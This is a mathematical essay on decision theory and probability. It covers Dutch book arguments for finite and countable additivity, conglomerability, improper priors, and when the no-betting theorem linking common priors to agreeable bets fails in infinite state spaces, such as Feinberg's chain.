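In 1994, Morris asked which prior beliefs prevent trade, and his answer depends on when people can trade. He uses Farkas' lemma to show that if people care only about expected money and can trade before anyone receives private information, they have a reason to trade unless their priors are identical. If they trade after each person learns her own type, preventing trade requires only that their conditional beliefs fit a common prior, so their priors may differ about how likely those types were.

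Full support suits this question because economists call an allocation efficient when no feasible trade would make somebody better off and nobody worse off. For people who know their own types and care only about expected money, such a trade is an acceptable bet. Morris's traders also have actual priors, and each gives all of her own types positive probability. Hellman and Pintér present the condition on self-contained parts as new, but Morris had already defined a seemingly similar condition, "weakly consistent" beliefs. It requires only that public events, which everyone knows whenever they happen, have positive weight.

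Assuming full support is reasonable if people started from one distribution and conditioned on what they learned, because nobody then reaches a type that had zero probability. It is harder to justify in a model of people who may be stubbornly wrong, because it rules out mistakes like Bob's. The condition is difficult even to formulate when there are infinitely many states.

The difference between the lower two rows can also depend on whether someone is certain or only nearly certain. In the second example, suppose Bob gives box 2 a probability of 1 per cent when he knows that the prize is in box 1 or 2, and gives box 3 a probability of 1 per cent when he knows that it is in box 3 or 4. Then (0.495, 0.005, 0.005, 0.495) is a common prior with full support, and no acceptable bet remains. A similar doubt does not remove the bet in the first example. If Bob gives box 4 a probability of 1 per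 cent when he knows that the prize is in box 3 or 4, he still expects to gain 0.97, and Anne still expects to gain 1/2.

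## One bettor and infinitely many states: finite or countable additivity

With infinitely many states, de Finetti's theorem still produces a probability from any prices that nobody can exploit, but the kind of probability depends on how many bets a bookie may combine. If he may combine only finitely many, the probability is finitely additive, which means that when finitely many events exclude one another, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their probabilities. Countable additivity, which extends this rule to infinite sequences of events, doesn't follow.

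### De Finetti's theorem with infinitely many states

Suppose Anne gives away a ticket that pays 1/n if the true state is n, where n can be any positive whole number. She loses at every state, but her loss approaches zero as n grows. De Finetti calls prices incoherent only if some finite combination of bets costs Anne at least some fixed positive amount at every state. By that standard, she can give this ticket away and still be coherent.

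To prove the theorem, we extend Anne's prices one payoff at a time. Suppose she has priced some events coherently. The price of a package made of finitely many tickets on these events and a fixed sum of money is then the total price of its parts. Two packages with the same payoff at every state must have the same price, because otherwise a bookie could sell her the more expensive one and buy the cheaper one from her. Similarly, no package costs more than the most it could pay.

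A payoff Y that she has not priced must cost at least as much as every package that never pays more than Y, and at most as much as every package that never pays less. These limits cannot conflict, since a package that never pays more than another never costs more. Any price within the limits keeps her coherent. With finitely many states, we can price every payoff in finitely many such steps, but with infinitely many we need the Hahn–Banach theorem. It guarantees suitable prices for all bounded payoffs at once but gives no formula for them.

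The price of a ticket on an event is then the event's probability, and these probabilities are finitely additive. Heath and Sudderth (1976), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, reach the same result by separating the combinations of Anne's bets from the payoffs that lose at least some fixed amount everywhere. A hyperplane can separate these two convex sets because the set of losing payoffs has an interior, since any payoff close enough to a loss of 1 everywhere is also a loss everywhere. In infinitely many dimensions, a hyperplane cannot always separate two disjoint convex sets if neither has an interior.

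The proof limits prices only by the highest and lowest payoffs, so it does not establish countable additivity. Given an infinite sequence of incompatible events, a ticket on the first n pays nothing at some states where a ticket on the whole sequence pays 1, however large n is. Countable additivity requires the difference between the two prices to shrink to zero as n grows, but the proof allows it to stay large.

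### A fair lottery over the whole numbers

De Finetti's example is a lottery with one ticket for every positive whole number and exactly one winning ticket. Anne has no reason to favour any number, so she prices all the tickets equally. The price cannot be positive. If it were 0.001, for example, a bookie could sell her 1,001 tickets for 1.001, and together they would pay at most 1. She therefore prices every ticket at 0. Some ticket is certain to win, so she prices a bet on that event at 1.

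No finite set of bets on single tickets can exploit these prices, because if the bets involve only the first N tickets and the winning number is above N, nobody pays anything. Adding bets on the certain event doesn't help the bookie, since they always break even. But a bookie who can make infinitely many bets can take every ticket from Anne for nothing, and she then has to pay him 1 whichever number wins.

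Anne might insist on being paid for each ticket. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) describes bets that meet this demand. On ticket n, she receives 1/2ⁿ if it loses and pays 2 if it wins. Each bet looks favourable because she gives the ticket probability zero of winning. But if she takes them all, she pays 2 on the winning ticket and receives less than 1 in total on the others.

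Countably additive prices would avoid these losses, but they could not treat the tickets equally, because infinitely many zeros add up to 0 and infinitely many equal positive numbers have no finite sum. Anne would have to put at least 99 per cent of her probability on some finite set of tickets, although infinitely many others remain. *Beyond finite additivity* (Howson, 2024) recounts that de Finetti rejected countable additivity because he thought it wrong to forbid a uniform distribution here. He defined coherence by finite sets of bets only, so the lottery prices are coherent, as the paper points out, even though an infinite set of bets guarantees Anne a loss.

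### Infinite sets of bets

Ernest Adams in 1962 and Jon Williamson in 1999 used books of infinitely many bets to argue for countable additivity. Lopez-Wild's *Countable Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the general construction. Let A₁, A₂, … be incompatible events, and let A be the event that one of them happens. Let p₁, p₂, … be Anne's prices for tickets on the Aᵢ, and p her price for a ticket on A. By finite additivity, no finite number of the pᵢ can add up to more than p, so the infinite sum cannot exceed p either. If her prices are not countably additive, the infinite sum falls short of p by some amount d. A bookie sells her the ticket on A and buys from her a ticket on every Aᵢ. The payouts cancel in every state, so she loses d.

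For example, suppose she prices the lottery tickets at 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. She sells them for 1/2 in total but pays 1 for the ticket on the certain event.

Vann McGee replied in 1999 with a book of infinitely many bets against someone whose probabilities *are* countably additive. A bookie tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and offers Anne the bets below, which continue in the same pattern.

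| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | −1 | 12 | −12 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | 0 | 32 | −32 | −1 |
| Never | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Each bet has an expected gain of 1. For instance, bet 2 costs 4 with probability 1/2 and pays 12 with probability 1/4. But Anne loses 1 in every case if she takes them all.

After n bets, Anne has lost 1 unless the first tails comes on the nth toss, in which case she has gained (n + 1)2ⁿ − 1. The probability of this prize is only 1/2ⁿ, but it is large enough to make her expected gain n. Each further bet replaces the prize with a larger, less likely one, so if the bets never stop, no prize remains and Anne loses 1 in every state.

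According to Lopez-Wild, Pettigrew concluded in a 2020 book that losing to an infinite book cannot be a sign of irrationality, since even countably additive beliefs do not prevent it. Lopez-Wild responds by restricting which infinite books count, using a result from lecture notes by the statistician David Freedman. If a bookie may combine infinitely many bets only when Anne's running total stays within some fixed bound, he can exploit her if and only if her prices are not countably additive. The lottery book meets this condition, since Anne's running total is always 0 or −1, but McGee's bets do not, because their prizes grow without limit.

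Lopez-Wild also states the restriction as a requirement that the expected gains from the finite parts of the book approach the expected gain from the whole. This version does not work, because it excludes the lottery book too. At Anne's prices, giving away any finite number of tickets has an expected cost of 0, while giving away all of them costs 1.

The same jump from 0 to 1 is her best defence. She would refuse to give away all the tickets in a single deal, because she knows what that would cost. The book exposes an inconsistency only if the value of a bounded infinite package must equal the limit of the values of its finite parts, and for probabilities that requirement is countable additivity. The argument therefore seems unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts countable additivity, just as the package principle was unlikely to persuade anyone who doubted finite additivity.

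Arntzenius and colleagues reject the step from single bets to infinite packages altogether. In their main example, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants as much apple as possible, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. Whatever else she takes, taking one more piece leaves her better off, but taking every piece is a disaster. Since this can happen without any uncertainty, they see no reason to think that infinitely many favourable bets must add up to a favourable package.

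Some infinite packages have no expected value. If Anne takes only the odd-numbered bets in the table, her expected gain would have to be the sum 3/2 − 13/4 + 31/8 − 81/16 + ⋯, whose running total swings between ever larger positive and negative numbers. Arntzenius and colleagues make this point with slightly different bets.

They advise someone who faces all the offers at once to choose among whole patterns of acceptance. Taking a million of McGee's bets is better than taking ten, but taking all of them is worse than taking none. If the offers come one at a time and she cannot bind herself to stop, she may lose without making any irrational choice. Meacham (2010) objects to this last claim in *Binding and Its Consequences*. He argues that excusing a decision rule whenever its disasters depend on an inability to bind oneself has surprising consequences elsewhere in decision theory, and he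 suggests that we should not accept the excuse.

### Probabilities outside the range of what one will learn

Finitely additive probabilities face a harder problem when Anne learns something. Suppose that she gives the odd numbers in the lottery a probability of 1/2. She will soon learn which of these sets contains the winning number:

{1, 2, 4}, {3, 6, 8}, {5, 10, 12}, …

Each set contains one odd number and two even ones, and every whole number belongs to exactly one set. Since Anne treats all the numbers alike, she will give the odd numbers a probability of 1/3 whatever she learns. Her present probability of 1/2 is outside the range of her later ones, so it fails the conglomerability test.

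A bookie can sell the bettor a ticket on the odd numbers for 1/2 today and buy it back for 1/3 tomorrow. De Finetti's restriction to finite sets of bets does little to protect her, because the bookie makes only two trades, although his plan covers infinitely many things she might learn. She also violates van Fraassen's reflection principle, even though she conditions on what she learns, because the law of total probability fails here.

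Arntzenius and colleagues point out that Anne can even choose what to believe by choosing which question to ask. If she asks which of a series of five-number sets contains the winning number, and each set has one odd number, her probability for an odd number will fall to 1/5. They accept this as a drawback of their view that reasonable people may have such probabilities.

Each set in this example has probability zero, so the usual formula for conditional probability does not apply, and we had to assume that Anne would treat the set's members equally. An example of Paul Lévy's, from Berti, Miranda and Rigo (2017), *Basic ideas underlying conglomerability and disintegrability*, avoids this assumption. In our version, a fair coin determines how two whole numbers are chosen. If it lands heads, the first number is 1, 2, 3, … with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …, and the second comes from de Finetti's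 lottery. If it lands tails, the two numbers swap roles.

Suppose Anne sees that the first number is 7. This had positive probability if the coin landed heads and zero probability if it landed tails, so she becomes certain of heads, as she would with any other first number. If she sees the second number instead, she becomes certain of tails, whatever the number is. Her initial probability of heads therefore falls outside the range of probabilities she could have afterward for at least one of these two ways of learning.

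The size of the failure depends on how far her probability is from countable additivity. Any finitely additive probability is a weighted average of a countably additive one and a "purely finitely additive" one, such as the uniform lottery. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane show in *The extent of non-conglomerability of finitely additive probabilities* that the weight on the purely finitely additive part limits how far an event's probability can lie outside the range of its conditional probabilities. According to Berti and colleagues, this result also implies that we can get as close to the limit as we like by choosing the event and the countable partition. A probability therefore passes the test for every countable partition if and only if it is countably additive.

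In the lottery the weight is 1, so the gap can be almost 1. Anne gives a probability of 0.99 to the event that the winning number is not a multiple of 100. If she sorts the numbers into sets that each contain 99 multiples of 100 and one other number, she will give that event a probability of only 0.01 once she learns which set contains the winner.

Countable additivity does not prevent similar failures when there are uncountably many cells. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine a dart that lands at random on a square board. A vertical strip covers a third of the board, and each vertical line in the strip is paired with one point outside the strip, so that every outside point is used. Someone who learns that the dart landed on a given line or its paired point will presumably think the line at least twice as likely as the point. She then gives the strip a probability of at least 2/3 whatever she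 learns, although she started at 1/3. She can avoid this by having no conditional probabilities for cells of probability zero, but then it is unclear what she should believe when she learns that the dart landed in one.

### Which later beliefs avoid a sure loss

The equivalence that Dubins (1975) proved in *Finitely Additive Conditional Probabilities, Conglomerability and Disintegrations* also holds for infinitely many cells. A probability that passes the conglomerability test for every bounded payoff is an average of the conditional probabilities, but the weights on the cells may be only finitely additive.

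Berti and colleagues derive this from de Finetti's theorem. For each payoff, they subtract Anne's present expected value from her expected value in each cell and list the results. If she passes the test, no list has all its entries below some fixed negative number. Sums and multiples of these lists are also such lists, so if we treat the cells as states and the lists as bets, no combination of the bets gives a sure loss. De Finetti's theorem then provides a probability over the cells under which every list averages zero, so Anne's present expected value for each payoff is the average of her later ones.

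Testing only events is too weak, even if Anne gets her later beliefs by conditioning. Berti and colleagues describe a finitely additive probability over the whole numbers and condition it on the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4} and so on, each of which has positive probability. This probability passes the test for every event but is not an average of its conditional probabilities. Dubins found that, for some partitions, some probabilities are not even close to any probability that is such an average.

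Heath and Sudderth start from the beliefs Anne holds after seeing an observation and ask when a customer can exploit them. Someone chooses a hidden number θ and then draws an observation x from a known distribution that depends on θ. Anne sees x and names prices for statements about θ. A customer who has also seen x places finitely many bets, with stakes that may depend on x. Anne's prices are coherent if no such scheme gives the customer an expected profit above some fixed positive amount for every θ.

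Heath and Sudderth (1978) prove that Anne's later probabilities are coherent if and only if they are the posteriors of some finitely additive prior. David Freedman and Roger Purves had proved the finite version in 1969. Dubins showed that some finitely additive priors have no posterior, so the theorem does not make every such prior safe to use.

It also gives a way to judge the "improper priors" that statisticians often use, which are weights with an infinite total. Suppose x has a normal distribution around θ, and Anne gives equal weight to all values of θ. Her posterior is then a normal distribution around x, which is coherent because a finitely additive prior that treats all locations alike produces the same posterior.

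Equal weights fail in another of their examples. Let θ be positive, and let x be equally likely to fall anywhere between θ/2 and 3θ/2. Equal weights on all positive values of θ then lead Anne to give "θ is at most x" a probability of

(log 3 − log 2)/log 3 ≈ 0.37,

whatever x is. But for every θ, the chance that x is at least θ is exactly 1/2. A customer who always buys a ticket on this statement for 0.37 expects a profit of 0.13, whatever θ is. Weights proportional to 1/θ would have given the ticket its correct price of 1/2.

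### Two people who condition the same distribution

When there are finitely many states, two people who condition one shared distribution cannot have an agreeable bet. *Charges and Bets*, by Hellman and Pintér, shows that they can when there are infinitely many. Its example resembles Lévy's but is simpler. The states are two copies of each whole number, (A, n) and (B, n), where A stands for heads on a coin and B for tails. The states (A, 1), (A, 2), (A, 3), … have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, which add up to 1/2. The B copies together have the other 1/2, but every finite set of them has probability zero.

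Anne learns the number n but not the letter, and Bob learns nothing. For every n, the state (A, n) has positive probability and (B, n) has none, so Anne becomes certain of A. Bob still gives each letter a probability of 1/2. Let Bob pay Anne 1 if the letter is A, and let her pay him 2 if it is B. Anne expects to gain 1 at every state, and Bob expects to gain −1/2 + 1 = 1/2. (The 2020 working paper prints 1 for Bob.)

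The averaging argument that ruled out such bets in the finite case fails here. The average of Anne's expected gains is 1, but her expected payoff under the shared distribution is 1/2 − 2 × 1/2 = −1/2. Before she learns n, she would even pay not to learn it, because she foresees that knowing n will lead her to accept a bet she now thinks unfavourable.

A prior, as defined at the start, is an average of a person's types. All of Anne's types give B a probability of zero, so every average of them does too, even if the weights are only finitely additive. The shared distribution gives B a probability of 1/2, so it is not a prior for Anne. It is a prior for Bob, because it is his only type, but it is not a common prior.

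Two people can disagree even more sharply in Lévy's example. If Anne sees the first number and Bob the second, she is certain of heads and he is certain of tails. These beliefs are common knowledge at every state, and each person would stake any amount on their own, although both conditioned the same distribution on what they saw.

Countable additivity does not rule out such bets if we are free to choose what people believe in cells of probability zero. In another example from Hellman and Pintér, the state is a number chosen uniformly between 0 and 1. They pair each number x below 0.9 with the number 0.9 + x/9, which lies between 0.9 and 1. Anne learns which pair contains the true number and thinks its two numbers are equally likely, while Bob again learns nothing. Anne pays Bob 1 if the number is below 0.9, and he pays her 2 otherwise. She expects to gain (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5, and he expects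 to gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7.

The uniform distribution is not a prior for Anne either. It gives the numbers below 0.9 a probability of 0.9, while all her types give them 0.5. But here the problem lies with her types. A short interval below 0.9 is nine times as long as the interval paired with it, so it would be more natural for her to give the lower number in each pair a probability of 0.9. The uniform distribution would then be an average of her types, and she would refuse the bet, expecting to lose 0.7.

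We cannot repair the example with the letters A and B in this way. Each n has positive probability, so a type can match the shared distribution within that cell only by giving B probability zero. No choice of types would make the shared distribution a prior for someone who learns n. *Finite additivity, another lottery paradox and conditionalisation* (Howson 2014) defends de Finetti's rejection of countable additivity and concludes from a lottery paradox that conditioning cannot be a general rule. If Anne follows this advice and still gives B probability 1/2 after learning n, she will refuse Bob's bet. But Lewis's Dutch book then works against her, because each n has positive probability.

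## Several people and infinitely many states: where the equivalence fails

In the last examples, Anne and Bob could bet because the distribution they had both conditioned was not a prior for both of them. A common prior still rules out agreeable bets when there are infinitely many states, but the converse in the no-betting theorem can fail, so people may have neither a common prior nor an agreeable bet. All priors in this section are countably additive unless stated otherwise.

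A bet is favourable if everyone expects a gain from it at every state. It is agreeable if those gains also never fall below some fixed positive number, called a floor. With finitely many states, the smallest expected gain is a floor, so every favourable bet is agreeable.

### The half that survives

With countably many states, the averaging argument from the finite case still shows that a common prior rules out all favourable bets, with or without a floor. Hellman proves that a common prior also rules out any bet from which nobody ever expects a loss and one person expects a gain at every state.

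The argument works only if the payoffs are bounded. Suppose the states are 1, 2, 3 and so on. Anne knows when the state is 1, but she cannot tell 2 from 3, 4 from 5, and so on. Bob cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, and so on. In every pair, the person who cannot tell the two states apart thinks the lower one is twice as likely as the higher. The distribution (1/2, 1/4, 1/8, …) is then a common prior. Now suppose that in state n, Bob pays Anne 2ⁿ − 1 if n is odd, and Anne pays Bob 2ⁿ − 1 if n is even. When the state is 2 or 3, Anne expects to gain 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 7 = 1/3. In every other pair, the person who cannot tell the two states apart also expects to gain 1/3, and in state 1 Anne gains 1.

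This example, from Hellman, has a common prior and even a floor. There is no contradiction, because Anne has no expected payoff under the common prior. Her payoffs multiplied by their probabilities are 1/2, −3/4, 7/8, −15/16 and so on, and their running total does not converge. They add up to 2/3 when grouped by Anne's cells and to −1/3 when grouped by Bob's.

Lehrer and Samet show that an unbounded favourable bet exists in every infinite type space in which all the states are connected, each cell is finite, and everyone gives positive probability to every state they cannot rule out. We therefore cannot use unbounded bets to tell whether people's beliefs are consistent.

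### Feinberg's chain

A row of overlapping pairs like this one occurs naturally when messages can get lost. Suppose Anne's computer may send a message to Bob's, after which the two computers automatically confirm each message they receive until one is lost. Let the state be one more than the total number of messages sent. If Anne's computer has sent one message and received nothing, she cannot tell whether her message or Bob's reply was lost, so she cannot tell state 2 from state 3. If Bob's computer has received nothing, he cannot tell state 1 from state 2. The economist Ariel Rubinstein introduced this "email game" in 1989.

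In an example published in *Characterizing common priors in the form of posteriors* (2000), Feinberg used the same cells to show that the no-betting theorem can fail. According to Morris, Feinberg's 1996 dissertation had already asked when the theorem holds in infinite type spaces. In the example, Bob thinks the two states in each of his pairs are equally likely. Anne thinks the same about her pairs, except those that begin at 2, 6, 14, 30 and so on, where she thinks the lower state is twice as likely as the higher.

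To look for a common prior, we give state 1 a weight of 1 and work along the chain. Bob's first pair gives state 2 the same weight, Anne's first pair halves it for state 3, and the weight then stays at 1/2 until the next exception:

| States | Weight of each | Total for these states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 to 6 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 7 to 14 | 1/4 | 2 |
| 15 to 30 | 1/8 | 2 |

There are infinitely many rows, and each adds 2 to the total weight, so the total is infinite. Any common prior would have to be a multiple of these weights and sum to 1. But every positive multiple also has an infinite total, and multiplying by zero gives a total of 0, so there is no common prior.

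There is no favourable bet either. Anne must receive something in state 1, say 1 unit. Bob must then receive more than 1 in state 2. Anne thinks state 3 is only half as likely as state 2, so she needs more than 2 in state 3. Bob needs more than 2 in state 4, and the payments stay above 2 until the exception at state 6, after which Anne needs more than 4 in state 7. She needs more than 8 in state 15, and so on. A smaller first payment would also keep doubling without limit. Since the payments go back and forth, each person's gains and losses are both unlimited. Hellman notes that even a bet with a limit on only one side is impossible.

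The positions of the exceptions matter. In their 2020 working paper, Hellman and Pintér put them at 2, 6, 14, 26, 42 and so on, so the rows grow by only four states at a time while the weights halve. The weights then total 10, and dividing by 10 gives an ordinary common prior. Their later work uses the right positions.

### Gains that shrink to nothing

Now suppose that Anne also thinks the states equally likely in every one of her pairs. All the weights are 1, so again there is no common prior, but this time a bounded favourable bet exists. In state n, Bob pays Anne 2 − 1/2ⁿ if n is odd, and Anne pays Bob that amount if n is even. Anne's payoffs are 3/2, −7/4, 15/8, −31/16 and so on. Bob expects to gain 1/8 on his first pair, and Anne expects to gain 1/16 on the pair of states 2 and 3. The expected gain halves with each further pair along the chain.

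These gains shrink to zero, so they have no positive lower bound, and the same is true of every bounded bet on this chain. If everyone had to expect a gain of at least 0.01, the payment would have to grow by at least 0.02 from each state to the next, and it would eventually exceed any limit.

Whether the no-betting theorem fails on the 50–50 chain therefore depends on the definition of "agreeable". Hellman, like Lehrer and Samet, requires only a positive expected gain at every state. Under that definition, the chain has an agreeable bet and no common prior, which is consistent with the theorem. Hellman and Pintér's 2020 paper requires a floor, and under that definition the chain has neither, so the theorem fails. Feinberg's chain has no agreeable bet and no common prior under either definition.

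A theorem that admits finitely additive probabilities as priors has to require a floor, or both alternatives could hold at once. On the 50–50 chain, Anne and Bob disagree, in a sense, only about where the chain ends. If we cut it off after a large even number of states, the uniform distribution is a prior for Bob and very nearly one for Anne. On the whole chain, a finitely additive probability can treat all the states alike, giving each probability zero, as in de Finetti's lottery. Gains that shrink to zero then average zero, so the usual argument against a bet no longer works.

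### One test for every chain

Lehrer and Samet work out which bets exist on every chain with these cells, provided that people give positive probability to both states of each pair. We can get their result with one change of variable. Let wₙ be the weight of state n, worked out along the chain as before, and let gₙ be the payment in state n multiplied by wₙ. On each pair of states n and n + 1, the person who cannot tell them apart pays in state n and receives in state n + 1. That person's expected gain is

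(gₙ₊₁ − gₙ)/(wₙ + wₙ₊₁).

A bet is therefore favourable exactly when g₁ is positive and the numbers gₙ keep rising.

The payment gₙ/wₙ must stay below some limit K. Since gₙ is never less than g₁, the weights can never fall below g₁/K. So if the weights come arbitrarily close to zero, there is no favourable bet. If they stay above some positive number, we can take gₙ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ, as on the 50–50 chain, and the payments are bounded.

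A floor of δ is more demanding, because gₙ must then rise by at least δ(wₙ + wₙ₊₁) at each step. These increases add up, so gₙ must be at least δSₙ, where Sₙ is the total of the first n weights. An agreeable bet can therefore exist only if each weight wₙ is at least some fixed fraction of Sₙ. When this holds, a payment of Sₙ/wₙ in state n gives an agreeable bet.

| Chain | Weights | Common prior | Favourable bet | Agreeable bet |
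|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower state always twice as likely | 1, 1/2, 1/4, … | Yes | No | No |
| Feinberg's | 1, 1, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/4, … | No | No | No |
| 50–50 | 1, 1, 1, … | No | Yes | No |
| Higher state always twice as likely | 1, 2, 4, … | No | Yes | Yes |

In the last chain the payments are 1, 3/2, 7/4, 15/8 and so on, and everyone expects to gain at least 2/3. Many other chains behave like those in the two middle rows. The weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … also shrink to zero but have an infinite total, so a chain with these weights behaves like Feinberg's. Weights that grow like a power of n, even the hundredth power, behave like those of the 50–50 chain, because each weight's share of the running total shrinks to zero as n grows.

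### Improper priors

Weights like these form a common improper prior. They fit everyone's types and have a finite total on each cell, but their total over all states may be infinite. They determine how likely one state is relative to another, which is all we need to work out a type, but they don't give the probability of any state before people learn something.

In 2006 the economist Aviad Heifetz conjectured that people lack a bounded favourable bet if and only if they have a common improper prior. Hellman proved one direction for countable state spaces, that such a bet exists whenever there is no common improper prior. Roughly, if every finite piece of the state space had a common prior, we could fit those priors together into a common improper prior for the whole space. So when there is no common improper prior, some finite piece has no common prior and therefore has an agreeable bet of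 its own. We can extend that bet to the remaining states with payments small enough to keep it bounded.

The 50–50 chain refutes the other half of the conjecture, since it has both a common improper prior and a favourable bet. Feinberg's chain has a common improper prior but no favourable bet. So when people have a common improper prior but no ordinary one, we have to look at the weights to tell whether a favourable bet exists. Outside chains, Lehrer and Samet give a partial rule. If all states are connected, everyone gives positive probability to every state they cannot rule out, and the weights stay above some positive number, then a favourable bet exists. They do not know how to construct the bet the rule guarantees, and they leave the general relation between improper priors and bets open.

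### Why the separation argument fails

Samet's proof for finite spaces relies on a gap between the sets of priors, but Feinberg's chain has no such gap. If we take the first ten rows of its table, which contain 2,046 states, and divide the weights by their total of 20, we get a prior for Bob, because the cut does not split any of his pairs. If we include one more state and rescale, we get a prior for Anne. The two distributions differ by about 1 part in 10,000 in total. This difference shrinks towards zero as we add rows, so the sets of priors come as close as we like without meeting, much as the cone with infinitely many columns came close to a point outside it. With more rows, the probability of state 1 also falls from 1/20 towards zero, as does that of every other state, so the distributions don't approach a probability distribution.

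Lehrer and Samet explain why we also can't start from the bets, as in the proof by Farkas' lemma, and rely on the multipliers to form a common prior. A probability distribution on countably many states is a list of weights with a finite total. Every bounded payoff gives a continuous linear rule that turns such lists into numbers, the payoff's expected value, and every such rule comes from a bounded payoff. In mathematical terms, the bounded payoffs are the dual of the summable lists. A hyperplane between two sets of distributions, when there is one, therefore supplies a bet.

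Not every continuous linear rule that assigns numbers to bounded payoffs comes from a summable list. One example starts from the long-run average, which is the limit of the average payoff over the first n states as n grows. This limit does not exist for every bounded payoff, but the Hahn–Banach theorem extends the rule to all of them. Under the extended rule, a constant payoff of 1 has the value 1, and a ticket on any single state has the value 0. If the rule came from a list of weights, every weight would be 0, so the constant payoff would also have the value 0.

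So the dual of the bounded payoffs is larger than the set of summable lists we started from. A hyperplane that separates sets of bets may come from one of these extra rules, and then it does not give a countably additive prior. This problem cannot arise with finitely many states, because payoffs and distributions are then lists of the same finite length, and each space is the dual of the other.

### Three levels of consistency

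Lehrer and Samet replace the single equivalence with three, which hold for any countable state space and finitely many people. They use distributions that are almost common priors. A distribution is an ε-prior for Anne if the absolute differences between it and one of her priors, summed over all states, total at most ε. It is a common ε-prior if it is an ε-prior for everyone.

| Level | Condition on beliefs | Condition on bets |
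|---|---|---|
| Weak consistency | There is a common ε-prior for every positive ε | No bet is agreeable |
| Consistency | As ε shrinks to zero, common ε-priors can give some cell a probability that shrinks infinitely more slowly | No bet is favourable |
| Strong consistency | There is a common prior | If everyone tolerates expected losses of up to ε, the gain that some person can expect at some state has a limit, which shrinks to zero with ε |

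The condition in the middle row follows from the usual averaging argument. A person's expected payoff under a common ε-prior differs from her expected payoff under one of her own priors by at most ε times her largest payoff. Because the payoffs sum to zero, people's expected gains under these priors of their own add up to at most a small multiple of ε. If somebody expected a fixed gain in a cell whose probability is far larger than ε, that gain alone would push the total above this limit.

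On Feinberg's chain, cutting off the weights after k rows gives a common ε-prior with ε close to 1/(k × 2ᵏ). Bob's first cell has probability 1/k, about 2ᵏ times ε, so no bet is favourable. If we cut off the 50–50 chain after n states, the same cell has probability 2/n, but ε is also about 2/n. No other choice of ε-priors makes ε negligible relative to the cell's probability, so a favourable bet is possible.

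The condition in the bottom row distinguishes Feinberg's chain from one with a common prior. Suppose first that people always think the lower-numbered state is twice as likely. If they tolerate expected losses of up to ε, Anne can expect at most 3ε in state 1. In the test for chains, tolerating these losses lets gₙ fall by up to ε(wₙ + wₙ₊₁) at each step, and the falls total at most 3ε over the whole chain.

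On Feinberg's chain they add up to infinity. Anne can therefore gain any amount in state 1, because the numbers gₙ still reach zero after finitely many states, and the bet can stop there. If people tolerate expected losses of 0.01, a bet that pays her 1 in state 1 must cover tens of millions of states, with some payments in the hundreds of thousands. The bet is bounded, but it shows that Feinberg's chain gives little practical protection against people who ignore small losses.

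With finitely many states, the three levels coincide, because common ε-priors with ε tending to zero always have a subsequence that converges to a common prior. With infinitely many states, the classification is complete, but its middle condition is hard to check and no longer refers to a single distribution that the people could have started from.

### Compact spaces

The original equivalence survives if nothing can escape to infinity. Feinberg proved it under a compactness condition, and Heifetz (2006), in *The positive foundation of the common prior assumption*, also studied when people's beliefs have a common prior. As Hellman and Pintér present the theorem, following Heifetz, it has these conditions:

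- The state space is compact and Hausdorff. Compactness means that whenever a collection of open sets covers the whole space, finitely many of them already do. Hausdorff means that any two states have neighbourhoods that do not overlap.
- Each type is a regular Borel probability measure, a standard kind of countably additive probability on such spaces.
- Types vary continuously, so a small change in the state makes only a small change in the expected value of any continuous payoff.
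- Bets consist of continuous payoffs.

Under these conditions, either a common prior or an agreeable bet exists, but not both. The definition of an agreeable bet doesn't have to require a floor on expected gains, because these gains vary continuously with the state and a continuous function on a compact space reaches its minimum. The sets of priors are compact too, so they cannot come arbitrarily close without meeting. The duality also holds, because every continuous linear rule on continuous payoffs comes from a regular measure, possibly with some negative weights.

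Feinberg's chain does not meet these conditions, since its states are infinitely many separate points. We can make it compact by adding a state ∞, which the numbered states approach. Types then vary continuously only if Anne and Bob are both certain of ∞ when it is the true state. But then the distribution that puts probability 1 on ∞ is a common prior.

The same addition gives every chain a common prior, including the one where the higher state is always twice as likely. Anne and Bob would still take the old bet in every numbered state of that chain. The new state has the same effect as the fifth box in the four-box example. Compactness is a reasonable assumption when the states already have a natural notion of closeness, but adding it just to save the theorem can produce a prior that gives the original states probability zero.

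A simpler repair works for countable spaces. In a 2012 version of the same paper, Hellman shows that if at least one person's set of priors is compact, a common prior still exists exactly when there is no bounded favourable bet. Having one person with only finitely many cells is enough, however many the others have. On the chains, both people have infinitely many cells.

### A common prior for everything but no part of it

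With uncountably many states, even the meaning of a common prior is less clear. In a finite space, a common prior that gives a self-contained part positive probability also yields a common prior for that part. *Common Prior Assumption in Belief Spaces* (Simon, 2000) describes four people who have a common prior for the whole space, but no smallest part that can be common knowledge among them has one. Their types vary continuously with the state, and each person's probability for any event is always 0, 1/2 or 1.

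Hellman and Levy discuss a version for two people in *Bayesian Games with a Continuum of States*. We can simplify it further with a dial and a fair coin. The dial's pointer starts at a random position, which Anne sees, but she doesn't see the coin. If the coin lands heads, someone turns the pointer back by a fixed angle before Bob looks. If it lands tails, the pointer stays where it is. Bob knows this rule but sees only the final position. Whatever position they see, Anne and Bob each think heads and tails are equally likely. The random position and the fair coin together give them a common prior.

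Suppose the coin lands heads with the pointer at position x. Anne cannot rule out tails at x. If it had landed tails there, Bob could not have ruled out heads with the pointer advanced by the fixed angle, and at that new position Anne could not have ruled out tails. If the angle is an irrational fraction of a full circle, the pointer never returns to x, however often we repeat this. The states we can reach from the true one form a 50–50 chain that is infinite in both directions. A common prior for the chain would have to give every state the same probability, which is impossible with infinitely many states. The whole space has a common prior only because each of these chains has probability zero.

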